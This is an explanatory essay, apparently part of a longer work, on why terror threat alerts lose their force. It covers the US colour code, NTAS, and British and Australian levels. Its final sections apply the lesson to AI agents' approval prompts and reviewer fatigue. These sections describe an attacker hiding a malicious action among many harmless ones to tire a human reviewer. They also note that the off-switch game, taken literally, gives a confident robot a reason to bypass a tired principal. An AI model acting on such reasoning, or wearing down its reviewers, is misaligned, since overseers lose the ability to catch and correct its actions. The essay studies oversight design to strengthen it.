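The American code lost more detail than it had to because it combined probability and severity on one scale. Suppose one plot has a 20% chance of killing ten people and another has a one-in-5,000 chance of killing 10,000. Each would kill two people on average, so both might get the same colour. But the best response may be more police patrols for the first and stocks of medicine for the second. When the government invited comments on the new system, the American Psychological Association suggested giving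 the two judgements separately, so that yellow might mean a "low probability of a high-severity event".

The levels also had no stated triggers. The *Homeland Security Advisory System* page of the Columbus, Georgia, Office of Homeland Security defined red, or "severe risk", as "a severe risk of terrorist attacks". Shapiro and Cohen (2007) point out in *Color Bind* that a federal plan from January 2001 had been much clearer, describing in detail the intelligence that would justify each of its levels.

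The colours also came with no instructions. The designers had expected federal agencies and local officials to spend a year deciding what measures they would take at each level. The White House would then choose the level that produced the measures it wanted. But the agencies had more pressing work and never wrote the plans, so orange, unlike the military's level Delta, had no agreed meaning. The federal government also had no power to order states, cities and companies to respond, so it had to persuade them that precautions were worthwhile.

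### Eight moves to orange

| Raised to orange | Lowered | Who was covered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 |
| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | Whole country | 30 |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | Whole country | 19 |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 |
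| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | Mass transit | 36 |
| 10 August 2006 | Still orange in November 2010 | Aviation, with red for flights from Britain for three days | Over 1,500 |

The national level was orange for 93 days in total, about 3% of the time the system was in use. It was yellow on all other days, and KVIA, a Texas television station, notes in its timeline that it never went lower. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System Review* still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

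When the White House lowered the threat level in September 2002, it gave the disruption of possible terrorist operations as one reason. Shapiro and Cohen therefore go slightly too far when they write that none of the eight alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. However, the public could not see whether the 2002 alert had contributed to the disruption. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, which took place in London, and Shapiro and Cohen found no evidence that the alert had led to them.

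Local officials did less in response to the alerts over time. The police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but did not take such unusual measures for later ones. Utah raised its state level for the first alert and kept it at yellow afterwards. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders in a red alert, but the state's security progress report for 2004–05 mentioned the colour code only once, in passing.

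### Why local officials did less

The Phoenix police may have stopped believing the alerts when no attack followed the first one, and they may also have found twelve-hour shifts too expensive to repeat. The federal government reimbursed only part of an alert's cost, and only for places that received certain security grants. Rural communities with no obvious terrorist target found the nationwide alerts confusing and expensive.

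Utah's officials gave a different reason: the later alerts lacked specific information. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations also wanted to know more about the type, place and time of a threat. The public advisory issued with the orange alert of May 2003 listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID.

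Ignoring a vague alert can be sensible even for someone who fully believes it. In Shapiro and Cohen's model, the people responsible for a possible target estimate their own risk by dividing the chance of an attack somewhere by the number of places the alert covers. Suppose a police chief believes that an orange alert means a 10% chance of an attack somewhere in the country, and that 1,000 cities are equally likely targets. The chance for her city is one in 10,000. Extra patrols that cost $200,000 and would avert $100 million of damage are worthwhile only if that chance exceeds one in 500, so she should not order them.

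If the alert instead names three cities, including hers, the chance rises to about 3.3%, and she should order the patrols. Even if earlier false alarms have halved her belief in the alerts, the chance is still about 1.7%, well above one in 500. In this example, the vague wording rather than the cry-wolf effect prevents her from acting.

The sixth alert, in August 2004, is a rough test of the cry-wolf effect. No attack had followed the first five, so a strong effect should have produced a weak response. But this alert identified financial firms in three places, and when the government ended it in November, it reported that local leaders and companies had put permanent protective measures in place. This evidence is limited, because it is the government's own account and New York's banks needed less persuading than most after the 2001 attacks. Still, it suggests that people would act on an alert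 even after several earlier ones had passed without an attack, if they could tell that it concerned them.

Polls of the public are harder to interpret. In March 2003, 73% of respondents could name the current level. Only 57% felt that the system provided useful information, and 9% said they had changed their daily routines because of the alerts. Officials often asked people not to change their routines, so the 9% does not necessarily mean the system failed. During the December 2003 alert, they advised the public to go ahead with holiday visits and trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran an advocacy group for better public warnings, told Congress that this advice made people wonder how serious the threat could be.

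Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, tested directly whether alerts still worried people. They used surveys, mostly in Michigan, that were already under way when the government issued a warning, and compared people interviewed in the six days after it with people interviewed earlier. The share concerned about an attack rose by about five percentage points on average, then fell back within a week. The effect seemed especially large for the last two warnings they could measure, so they concluded that earlier false alarms had not made the public jaded.

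Some of their comparisons relied on few interviews, and being concerned is different from taking precautions. But if officials in Phoenix and Utah were like these respondents, they could have kept believing the alerts while doing less about them. Expense and vagueness would explain their weaker response better than disbelief would.

### Suspicions about politics

A recipient may also doubt that the warner is honest, even if there have been no false alarms.

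In February 2003 the government lowered the level from orange to yellow. It said that the intelligence had changed and the Muslim pilgrimage season had passed. But an anonymous official told the press that the administration wanted to be able to raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red, which would have closed public facilities and might have caused panic. Eighteen days later the level was orange again. If the official was right, the administration had understated the danger so that it could raise the level later, which is the opposite of threat inflation. Either way, people who heard the official's explanation had reason to doubt that the colour depended only on the threat.

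Officials also made statements that did not match the colour. On 26 May 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft said al-Qaeda was almost ready to attack the United States, but DHS kept the level at yellow. Ridge raised the level for the financial firms on 1 August, days after the Democratic Party's convention, and credited "the president's leadership in the war against terror" for the intelligence. In a poll that week, 40% of respondents thought politics at least partly explained the increases in the threat level.

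In 2005, after leaving office, Ridge said that some people had been "really aggressive about raising it, and we said, 'For that?'" Shapiro and Cohen read this as tacit confirmation of political pressure. They may be right, but an official who feared missing an attack could also have pressed hard for an alert on weak evidence.

Robb Willer, a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, tried to measure whether the president gained from the warnings. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) describes how he compared terror alerts reported in the *Washington Post* from February 2001 to May 2004 with Gallup's polls. George W. Bush's approval rating rose by 2.75 percentage points after a warning, even when Willer allowed for the economy and other major events. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose.

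Willer's estimate does not show that anyone issued a warning for political gain, since honest warnings might have had the same effect. The effect of warnings is also difficult to separate from that of the events around them. The government raised the level on 17 March 2003, the same day that Bush gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum, and his approval rose sharply as the war began.

Davis and Silver found no net rise in approval after the other warnings they studied, but they may have had too few interviews to detect a small one. A survey that reaches 200 people in the week after a warning, for example, has a margin of error of about seven points. They also found that fear no longer helped Bush by the spring of 2004. Among people in Michigan who were very concerned about another attack, 29% rated his performance as good or excellent, compared with 59% of those who were not concerned at all. Frightening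 voters that summer may well not have helped him.

### Agreed actions and fair procedures

Shapiro and Cohen thought that a warning system could win trust without revealing secrets if people understood how it worked and considered it fair. Psychologists call this kind of fairness "procedural fairness". When people cannot tell whether an authority is trustworthy, they are more likely to comply with its decisions if they think the procedure behind them was just. The evidence comes from other settings, such as obedience to the law, so applying it to terrorism alerts is an inference.

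Under one proposal, the federal government would negotiate with states, cities and companies before any crisis. The colour of the threat level alone would call for cheap and obvious steps, such as updating telephone lists. The government could add specific measures for a named region, such as escorts for dangerous cargo or twice as many guards at certain factories. The negotiations would settle how strong the intelligence had to be before the government asked for each measure, with a higher standard for more expensive ones. A factory manager asked to double the guard could then infer that the evidence was strong without seeing it.

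France and Spain already had response plans of this sort. When France raised its level to red after the London bombings of July 2005, it sent more gendarmes to railway stations. The French government could order such measures, but the American government would have needed agreement from the people who had to pay for them. Shapiro and Cohen suggested starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas and making participation a condition of their security grants.

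Negotiations could also reveal conflicting plans. In one exercise, organisers learned that a major city intended to evacuate its residents into a neighbouring state if terrorists set off a radioactive bomb. The city had not told the state, whose plan for a red alert included closing its highways.

An agreed standard helps only if the government keeps to it. In September 2003 DHS decided to raise the level only when it had credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil. It later raised the level for mass transit after the London bombings, although Secretary Michael Chertoff said the country had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. The alert may still have been sensible, because an attack on one city's trains can inspire imitators elsewhere. In that case the mistake was adopting a rule that DHS would not want to follow.

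### The 2009 review

In 2009 DHS Secretary Janet Napolitano asked a task force to review the system. The task force's 17 members included Democrats and Republicans, mayors, governors and police executives, and the Associated Press (2009) reported that the balance was partly meant to protect her from criticism if she changed the code. According to the main findings, reproduced on the website Security Debrief, the members concluded that the system had worked reasonably well for governments and companies, which had used it to plan. Among the public, they found indifference at best and a disturbing lack of confidence at worst.

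The members split evenly on whether to keep the colours but agreed on several other changes:

- Alerts should name the region and industry at risk, explain the threat and suggest actions.
- Three levels should replace five, with "guarded" as the normal level.
- An alert should end after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.
- Afterwards, the government should tell the public what had happened to the threat.

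The 15-day limit addresses the problem that raising a threat level is easier than lowering it. An official who lowers the level will be blamed if an attack follows, but few people will notice if she leaves it too high. Because alerts expire automatically under the limit, officials have to justify each extension. The alert for financial firms would have needed six renewals, and the orange level for aviation more than 100.

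If the government told the public what happened to each threat, people could learn that police had arrested someone or that a plot had moved abroad, and treat the alert as a near miss. But the government would often have to say that it still did not know whether the threat had been real. Admitting this would show people how many alerts had come to nothing, which might make them less likely to believe the next one.

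### The replacement and its silence

In 2011 DHS replaced the colour code with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS). It began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for an impending one, and had no permanent level. Each alert had to suggest practical steps and carry an expiry date, which the secretary could extend after a review. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, a local guide for residents, calls the expiry date a "sunset provision".

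DHS issued no alert when American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, despite widespread speculation about revenge attacks. According to Grossman, it had still not issued any alerts under the new system by May 2015. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 was therefore a miss, although DHS could not have warned of a plot it did not know about.

DHS had stopped issuing frequent vague alerts, but their absence was no easier to interpret. Because DHS published no clear triggers for an alert, outsiders could not tell whether no credible threat had appeared in four years, DHS had set its warning threshold very high, or officials preferred to tell the police in private.

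In December 2015 DHS added a third product, the "bulletin", for information that did not concern a specific threat. The first one warned about people in the United States who became radicalised on their own, and was to last six months. DHS renewed it in June 2016 and again that November. Wein, a former DHS adviser, complained in *Back to Threat-Level Orange* (2016) that the text was as vague as before and predicted that the public would ignore warnings that never ended, but he gave no evidence of how people were responding. In November 2017 DHS issued another six-month bulletin, in which it said it had used such bulletins since 2015 to highlight "the continuing terror threat".

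The expiry dates did not prevent this, because nobody had said what evidence a renewal required. An official who would be blamed for ending a warning too soon could renew it. The expiry period also needs to suit the threat. Fifteen days may be right for a suspected plot, but the danger from people who radicalise themselves lasts for years. A bulletin about that danger will either expire while the danger remains or become permanent.

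### Public warnings during the Iran war

In June 2025, after American bombers struck Iran's nuclear facilities, DHS published an NTAS bulletin warning of a heightened danger of Iranian retaliation. It expired on 22 September. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger operation against Iran, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. DHS sent a bulletin to police forces that day but had issued no public alert or bulletin by 2 March, according to Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026).

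The police bulletin gave details that a colour leaves out. It described a large physical attack as unlikely, targeted attacks by Iran and its allies as a persistent threat, and minor cyberattacks as the main short-term concern. Police in New York, Washington, Los Angeles and Philadelphia announced extra security, although New York and Washington said they knew of no credible threat. The public learned of the bulletin's contents because ABC News reported them.

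HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article in a homeland security magazine, argued that the public silence was hard to justify when a smaller operation had led to a bulletin the year before. A notice on the NTAS website said that the site was last updated on 17 February and that nobody was actively managing it because DHS's funding had lapsed. Anyone who took no warning as a sign of safety was relying on a warning system that might not have been working, as Israel's leaders had done with their wiretaps in 1973.

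On 1 March a gunman killed two people and injured 14 in Austin, Texas. He was wearing a shirt with an Iranian flag design, and the authorities began investigating whether the war had inspired him. *‘A lack of consistency’* (Talcott, 2026) describes an argument inside the administration between officials who wanted to share information with the public as it arrived and others who feared causing panic. News reports also said the White House had blocked a memo warning state and local authorities of an increased threat. The White House replied that "nothing was blocked", and another official said the memo was a draft going through the usual review and identified no specific threat to the public.

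One official who favoured releasing warnings more freely told Talcott that they were mostly "theater", but that holding one back made a small matter look huge. A government that has routinely published vague bulletins can create suspicion by stopping.

The fear that public alerts will cause panic has some basis. During the orange alert of February 2003, Americans rushed to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows against a chemical attack. But the other alerts that Davis and Silver studied generally raised concern by only a few points for a few days. A public version of the 2026 police bulletin, which called a large attack unlikely, might have reassured as many people as it frightened.

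### Levels in Britain and Australia

Shapiro and Cohen cited Britain as an example of a country that kept its threat levels secret and warned the public only when people could do something to protect themselves. Britain had followed that policy for years, but in August 2006 the government began publishing a national threat level. The scale now has five levels, which describe only how likely an attack is. "Substantial" means that an attack is likely, "severe" that it is highly likely, and "critical" that it is highly likely in the near future. A separate set of response levels governs security measures, so officials do not have to overstate the likelihood of an attack to get more guards.

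Britain also keeps politicians further from the decision. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of intelligence and police analysts, sets the level for international terrorism independently of ministers, whereas an American cabinet secretary decides whether to issue an NTAS alert. The British public therefore has less reason to suspect that an election has influenced the level, though the analysts can still be wrong and may still worry about being blamed for missing an attack.

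The British level was "severe" from August 2014 to November 2019, except for a few days at "critical" after each of two bombings in 2017, at a concert in Manchester and on a London Underground train. Raising the level after an attack is too late to warn of that attack, but it can warn of accomplices who are still free. The level fell to "substantial" in February 2022.

Australia had a four-level public system when Shapiro and Cohen wrote, and it too rated only the probability of an attack. Australian officials left the level unchanged after the London bombings of July 2005, although the United States raised its level to orange for mass transit. Critics still complained that the system was too general and did more to worry people than to stop terrorists. A five-level scale replaced it in 2015.

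Australia lowered its threat level from "probable" to "possible" in November 2022 and raised it again in August 2024. Mike Burgess, the head of the domestic security service, explained that "probable" meant a greater than 50% chance of an attack or attack planning in Australia within twelve months. This is more informative than "severe risk" because it gives a probability and a period. But the threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because a security service that looks hard enough will probably find somebody planning an attack in most years.

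### When a level rarely moves

A threat level that hardly ever changes gives people little information about any particular day. Suppose attacks come on 0.2% of days, as in the earlier example, and an attack is ten times as likely on an orange day as on a yellow one. If orange is in force on about 3% of days, as it was for the United States as a whole, the chance of an attack is about 1.6% on an orange day and 0.16% on a yellow one. People would therefore learn from a yellow level only that the danger was slightly below average, and more than three-quarters of all attacks would come on yellow days.

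People also have little reason to keep looking at a sign that never changes. A traveller who passed through American airports every month from 2007 to 2010 would have heard each time that the level was orange. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit, and the level stayed orange. An unchanging announcement could not help the traveller decide whether to be more careful on a particular day.

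A steady threat level may be accurate. If the danger of terrorism stays much the same for five years, the level should too, because changing it to hold people's attention would overstate or understate the threat. A steady level can still guide long-term decisions, such as whether a city should build barriers around its busiest squares or a company should hire permanent guards, but it cannot also alert people to immediate danger.

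Warnings are harder to act on when a government uses the same kind of message to report new intelligence and to describe a continuing threat. The first orange alert, on 10 September 2002, was a response to intelligence about attacks timed for the anniversary of 11 September. ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) reported that a bulletin 24 years later warned that foreign terrorist groups "continue to encourage attacks". That warning may well be true, but a police chief deciding whether to put her officers on longer shifts needs to know whether anything has changed since the last one.

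## When an AI agent should interrupt the person it works for

AI agents are programs that take actions such as editing files, sending emails or making payments. The person an agent acts for is its principal. A police chief can set aside a vague bulletin, but an agent's question is harder to ignore because the agent usually stops work until someone answers. Many agents send approval prompts, which ask the principal for permission before an action. Approval fatigue is the decline in how carefully a principal reviews these prompts as they accumulate.

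An agent can take an action, ask first, or not act. The best choice depends on how much harm the action might do and how carefully the principal will review a request for approval. She may review the fortieth request of the day less carefully than the first.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) is an early treatment of this choice. It describes LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

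Suppose the outcomes have these values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | She wants a meeting | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these invented values, LookOut should do nothing if the chance that she wants a meeting is below 22%, ask if it is between 22% and 89%, and act if it is above 89%. A question is more of a nuisance if she is busy. If the values of asking drop to 0.8 and 0.5 to reflect this, LookOut should ask only between 45% and 71%. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also bothers a user more when she is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Users could set LookOut's thresholds themselves.

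*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) applied similar reasoning to alerts about new email. Its system would use the user's calendar, the sounds in her office and her computer activity to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. It would send an alert only if the benefit of telling her now, rather than waiting for her to check her email, outweighed the disruption. People also differ in how disruptive they find interruptions, so the survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) recommends models tailored to each user.

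Horvitz and his colleagues also proposed combining messages. Suppose five messages are each worth $1 to the user if she hears about them now, and each alert costs her $2 in lost concentration. Five separate alerts would leave her $5 worse off, but one longer alert that cost her $3 would leave her $2 better off. An agent could combine approval prompts in the same way, although the principal might approve a long list without reading all of it.

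### What a question is worth

LookOut's questions were about the user's own wishes, so she was unlikely to answer them wrongly. An approval prompt may require the principal to spot a danger in a command she did not write, and she can miss it. Asking her is worthwhile when the expected harm she would prevent outweighs the burden of interrupting her. This is the cost-loss rule with the expected loss multiplied by her chance of stopping a bad action.

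Suppose an agent wants to run a command with a 2% chance of doing $500 of damage, so the expected harm is $10. Interrupting the person it works for costs $2 of her time. If she is alert and approves only 10% of bad actions, asking her prevents $9 of the expected harm, for a net gain of $7. If she is tired and approves 90% of bad actions, asking her prevents only $1, for a net loss of $1.

Asking the principal about this command is worthwhile as long as she stops more than 20% of bad actions. The agent should ask whenever the chance of the damage exceeds about 0.4% if she is alert, but only when it exceeds 4% if she is tired.

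Even when acting is worth more than asking, the agent should not necessarily go ahead. The table below compares all the options for two actions with the same expected harm of $10 but different average benefits. We assume that the principal never refuses a harmless action.

| Average benefit | Act | Ask an alert principal | Ask a tired principal | Leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $17 | $9 | $0 |
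| $6 | −$4 | $3 | −$5 | $0 |

If the principal is tired, the agent should take the action worth $20 without asking. It should skip the action worth $6 or, if it can wait, hold it until the principal has rested.

### A limited supply of attention

The $2 cost covers the interruption itself but not its effect on later reviews. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day with a total expected harm of $1,000, and the riskiest 20 account for 80% of that harm. If the agent asks about all 100, the principal gets tired and approves 90% of the bad actions, but if it asks only about the riskiest 20, she stays alert and approves 10%.

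| Policy | Expected harm stopped | Cost of interruptions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 100 actions | 10%, or $100 | $200 | −$100 |
| Ask about the riskiest 20 | 72%, or $720 | $40 | $680 |

The agent should consider how each interruption affects the principal's response to the others, rather than apply the interruption rule to each action separately. The other 80 actions carry $2.50 of expected harm each, and an alert principal would prevent $2.25 of it, slightly more than the $2 cost of interrupting her. But if a twenty-first question lowers her chance of stopping a bad action from 90% to 89%, she will let through another $8 of harm from the 20 riskiest actions, far more than the question's net benefit of at most $0.25.

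Several agents working for the same person can exhaust her. If five agents may each ask 20 questions a day, she could receive 100. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can develop unnoticed before any particular failure. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends clear criteria for when an agent should pause for human input, and treats oversight as a problem of dividing scarce attention among many agents.

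A budget is useful only if someone can tell how alert the principal is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how her acceptance rate changes with fatigue and rotating people between tasks. But a rising acceptance rate may mean either that she is tired or that the agent is proposing better actions. Designers could learn more by occasionally inserting an action they know to be bad and seeing whether she rejects it, though each test would also use up some of her attention.

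### A model in which more oversight is less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled this problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard, a program that checks each action before it runs, gave every action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the others. It allowed actions below a threshold and escalated the rest to a human reviewer.

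The guard was not very good at telling these actions apart. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. Turan chose a penalty of 50 points for allowing an action that the guard should have blocked and one point for escalating a safe action. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, but that calculation assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes.

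Turan then added fatigue to the model. The reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore stop every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, half of those around her 50th, and one in five from her 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
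|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of them, but Turan emphasises that this is a modelling result. It follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not from measurements of how reviewers tire. The risk labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

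The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In this model, if the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, extra requests at the end could not make the system less safe, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one in five dangerous actions. An agent usually cannot sort its actions by risk, because it must finish one step before it knows what the next will be.

An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones, much as Egypt held military exercises before it attacked Israel in 1973. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that escalated only 26%, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, but after 250 that guard did no better than the first.

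### When an agent has reason to defer

Approval fatigue may lead the person an AI agent works for to stop heeding its alarms, as leaders may do after false warnings. An agent that marks every command "high risk" makes this worse, as intelligence services do when they call every attack "imminent". The agent may also lose its reason to defer to her judgement. This second effect matters more for an AI agent than for an intelligence officer. An officer whom the prime minister ignores cannot call up the reserves himself, but an agent may be able to carry out the action it is asking about.

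*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how much she would value a proposed action. It can act without her consent, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

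If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is confident that the action is good, because the robot learns something from her decision.

Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. The value of waiting depends on the human:

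| What the human does | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Allows every good action and stops every bad one | 8 |
| Allows every good action and 90% of bad ones | 4.4 |
| Allows everything | 4 |
| Allows 90% of actions, whatever their value | 3.6 |

When a tired human allows nearly every action, the robot loses most of the benefit of waiting for her decision, but waiting is still no worse than acting at once. The game has no penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, the robot would do slightly better acting at once than asking the human who allows 90% of bad actions. If the human refuses actions at random, waiting is worse than acting at once even without a penalty.

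Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor. They express the tradeoff in a formula for the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option:

Advantage of waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × P

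Here μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, and σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. R measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and P is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The formula applies when the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. Waiting is most useful when the robot is very unsure and the human's decision depends strongly on how good the action is.

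A human who allows everything has an R of zero. If the robot expects the action to be good, she never overrules it, so P is also zero and waiting has no advantage. If the robot expects the action to be bad, she always overrules it by approving, so the robot would do better to switch itself off than to ask. The examples of the tired principal and the $6 action led to the same conclusion.

The paper's usual model of human error, "noisy rationality", does not describe approval fatigue well. In that model, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but a tired principal may approve a disastrous change as automatically as a trivial one. The game also has only one decision and a human who is always available. Her error rate is fixed at the start, so the robot cannot tire her by asking too often.

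Designers cannot solve the problem just by making an agent less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that unnecessary uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is very sure what the human wants and knows she is irrational has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is very unsure asks her too often to be of much use.

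Taken literally, the game gives a robot a reason to bypass its principal when it is confident and she is tired. Designers can, however, decide how often the robot asks for approval separately from whether she can switch it off. She may be better off with fewer approval prompts, but she still needs a working off switch, because she may later notice something she missed in a prompt.

### Asking a mentor to choose

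*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a program already known to be safe. The mentor chooses the action instead of approving one the agent has proposed. This may make it harder to approve actions by habit, although choosing an action takes more effort than clicking a button.

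Their agent gives a probability to each of many models of how the world works. It keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to the mentor if its estimate of what she could achieve beats that result by at least a random margin, or if every plan might earn nothing.

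Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent's own plan does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance it asks for help falls towards zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, provided that the event belongs to a broad class that the agent's models can represent. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it in advance.

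The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic for this last guarantee to mean much. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w, where β is the share of its belief that the agent covers and w is the probability it initially gave to a model in which the event wipes out all future reward. If w is 0.1%, covering 95% of its belief guarantees nothing, and the agent must cover 99.999% for the guarantee to hold with at least 99% probability.

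These results don't require the mentor to be a good decision-maker, but if she is a poor one, matching her performance is a low standard. Preventing a catastrophe requires more of her, because the agent may hand her the decision that causes one. Cohen and Hutter therefore say that people must trust the mentor not to cause it. If she gets tired, people must be able to trust her then too.

The mentor must also be available at every step. The agent asks less and less over time, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how many questions it asks early on, so it might exhaust a human mentor. They also say the full agent would require too much computation to build, except with very simple models of the world.

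*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) concerns an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. This goal is demanding because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The mentor can again be imperfect, but she must follow a fixed policy, which rules out a human whose answers get worse as the questions accumulate.

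An agent can avoid repetitive questions by asking only about unfamiliar situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent proceeds alone if its situation closely resembles one it has already asked about. An agent in a new job would still have many questions, and if a tired mentor made a mistake the first time, the agent could repeat it.

### Who chooses the questions

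An agent that limits how often it asks may leave out the questions that matter most. If it mistakes a harmful command for a harmless one, it will run the command without asking, and the principal will have no chance to catch the mistake. In the earlier example, the riskiest 20 actions carried 80% of the expected harm. If the agent judges risk so badly that the 20 it selects carry only 10%, an alert principal will stop 9% of the harm, slightly less than the 10% that a tired principal stops by reviewing everything.

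*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can change an action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to represent situations in which forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

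Under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting more independently provably cannot make the human worse off by doing so. The agent's and the human's incentives must fit together in a particular way, and asking must be a burden for the agent. Designers would have to set the rewards and penalties to meet these conditions. In tests with software tools, the agent and its overseer learned to coordinate and committed fewer safety violations. However, a language model stood in for the human, so the tests did not show how a person would tire.

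People can avoid relying entirely on the agent's judgement by deciding in advance which actions always require permission. For example, an agent might have to ask before it deletes the only copy of a file, transfers money or publishes private data. The agent then only has to recognise the type of action, not estimate how likely it is to go wrong. Irreversible actions are good candidates because a mistake cannot be repaired, while waiting for an answer often causes only a delay.

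A stop is more reliable if the agent cannot skip it. Turan notes that the guard in *Oversight Has a Capacity* works only because the developer has configured the agent to ask. Routing every action through a separate gateway would be safer, and running the agent without direct access to files or networks would be safer still, because it could then act only through the guard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar control for agents with legal powers. A system outside the agent decides when a human must approve an action, and after approval it carries out only that exact action.

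Mandatory stops can cause fatigue if they are too broad. A rule against deleting files without permission would also stop an agent from deleting software packages it can download again in a minute. But a narrow list has gaps, because several steps that look harmless can together cause a disaster. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then uploads the file. A rule that covers only irreversible actions might catch the upload, but the principal would also need to see the earlier steps to understand the danger.

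*Law at the Speed of AI* would respond to too many approval requests by narrowing what the agent may do or by requiring a second approver. If reviewers make mistakes independently, two attentive reviewers who each approve 10% of bad actions will together let through only 1%, while two tired reviewers who each approve 90% will let through 81%. Narrowing the agent's powers is therefore the better response when all the reviewers are tired. The proposal also records who approved each action, so careless approvals can be traced, but it does not address the quality of the reviewer's judgement.

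Turan suggests that principals could free up attention by permitting the guard to decide whole categories of action, as long as they can withdraw the permission later. The record of past approvals could help them choose the categories. But 200 approvals in a row are weak evidence that a type of action is safe if the principal had stopped reading the prompts by the fiftieth.

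## What users do when AI agents ask too often

Users of coding agents approve nearly every request for permission, and many switch the requests off. These agents write and run software on their users' computers. They are useful for studying approval fatigue because they ask often and their developers can count the answers. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it now offers automated checks to replace most approval prompts.

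### What the user sees

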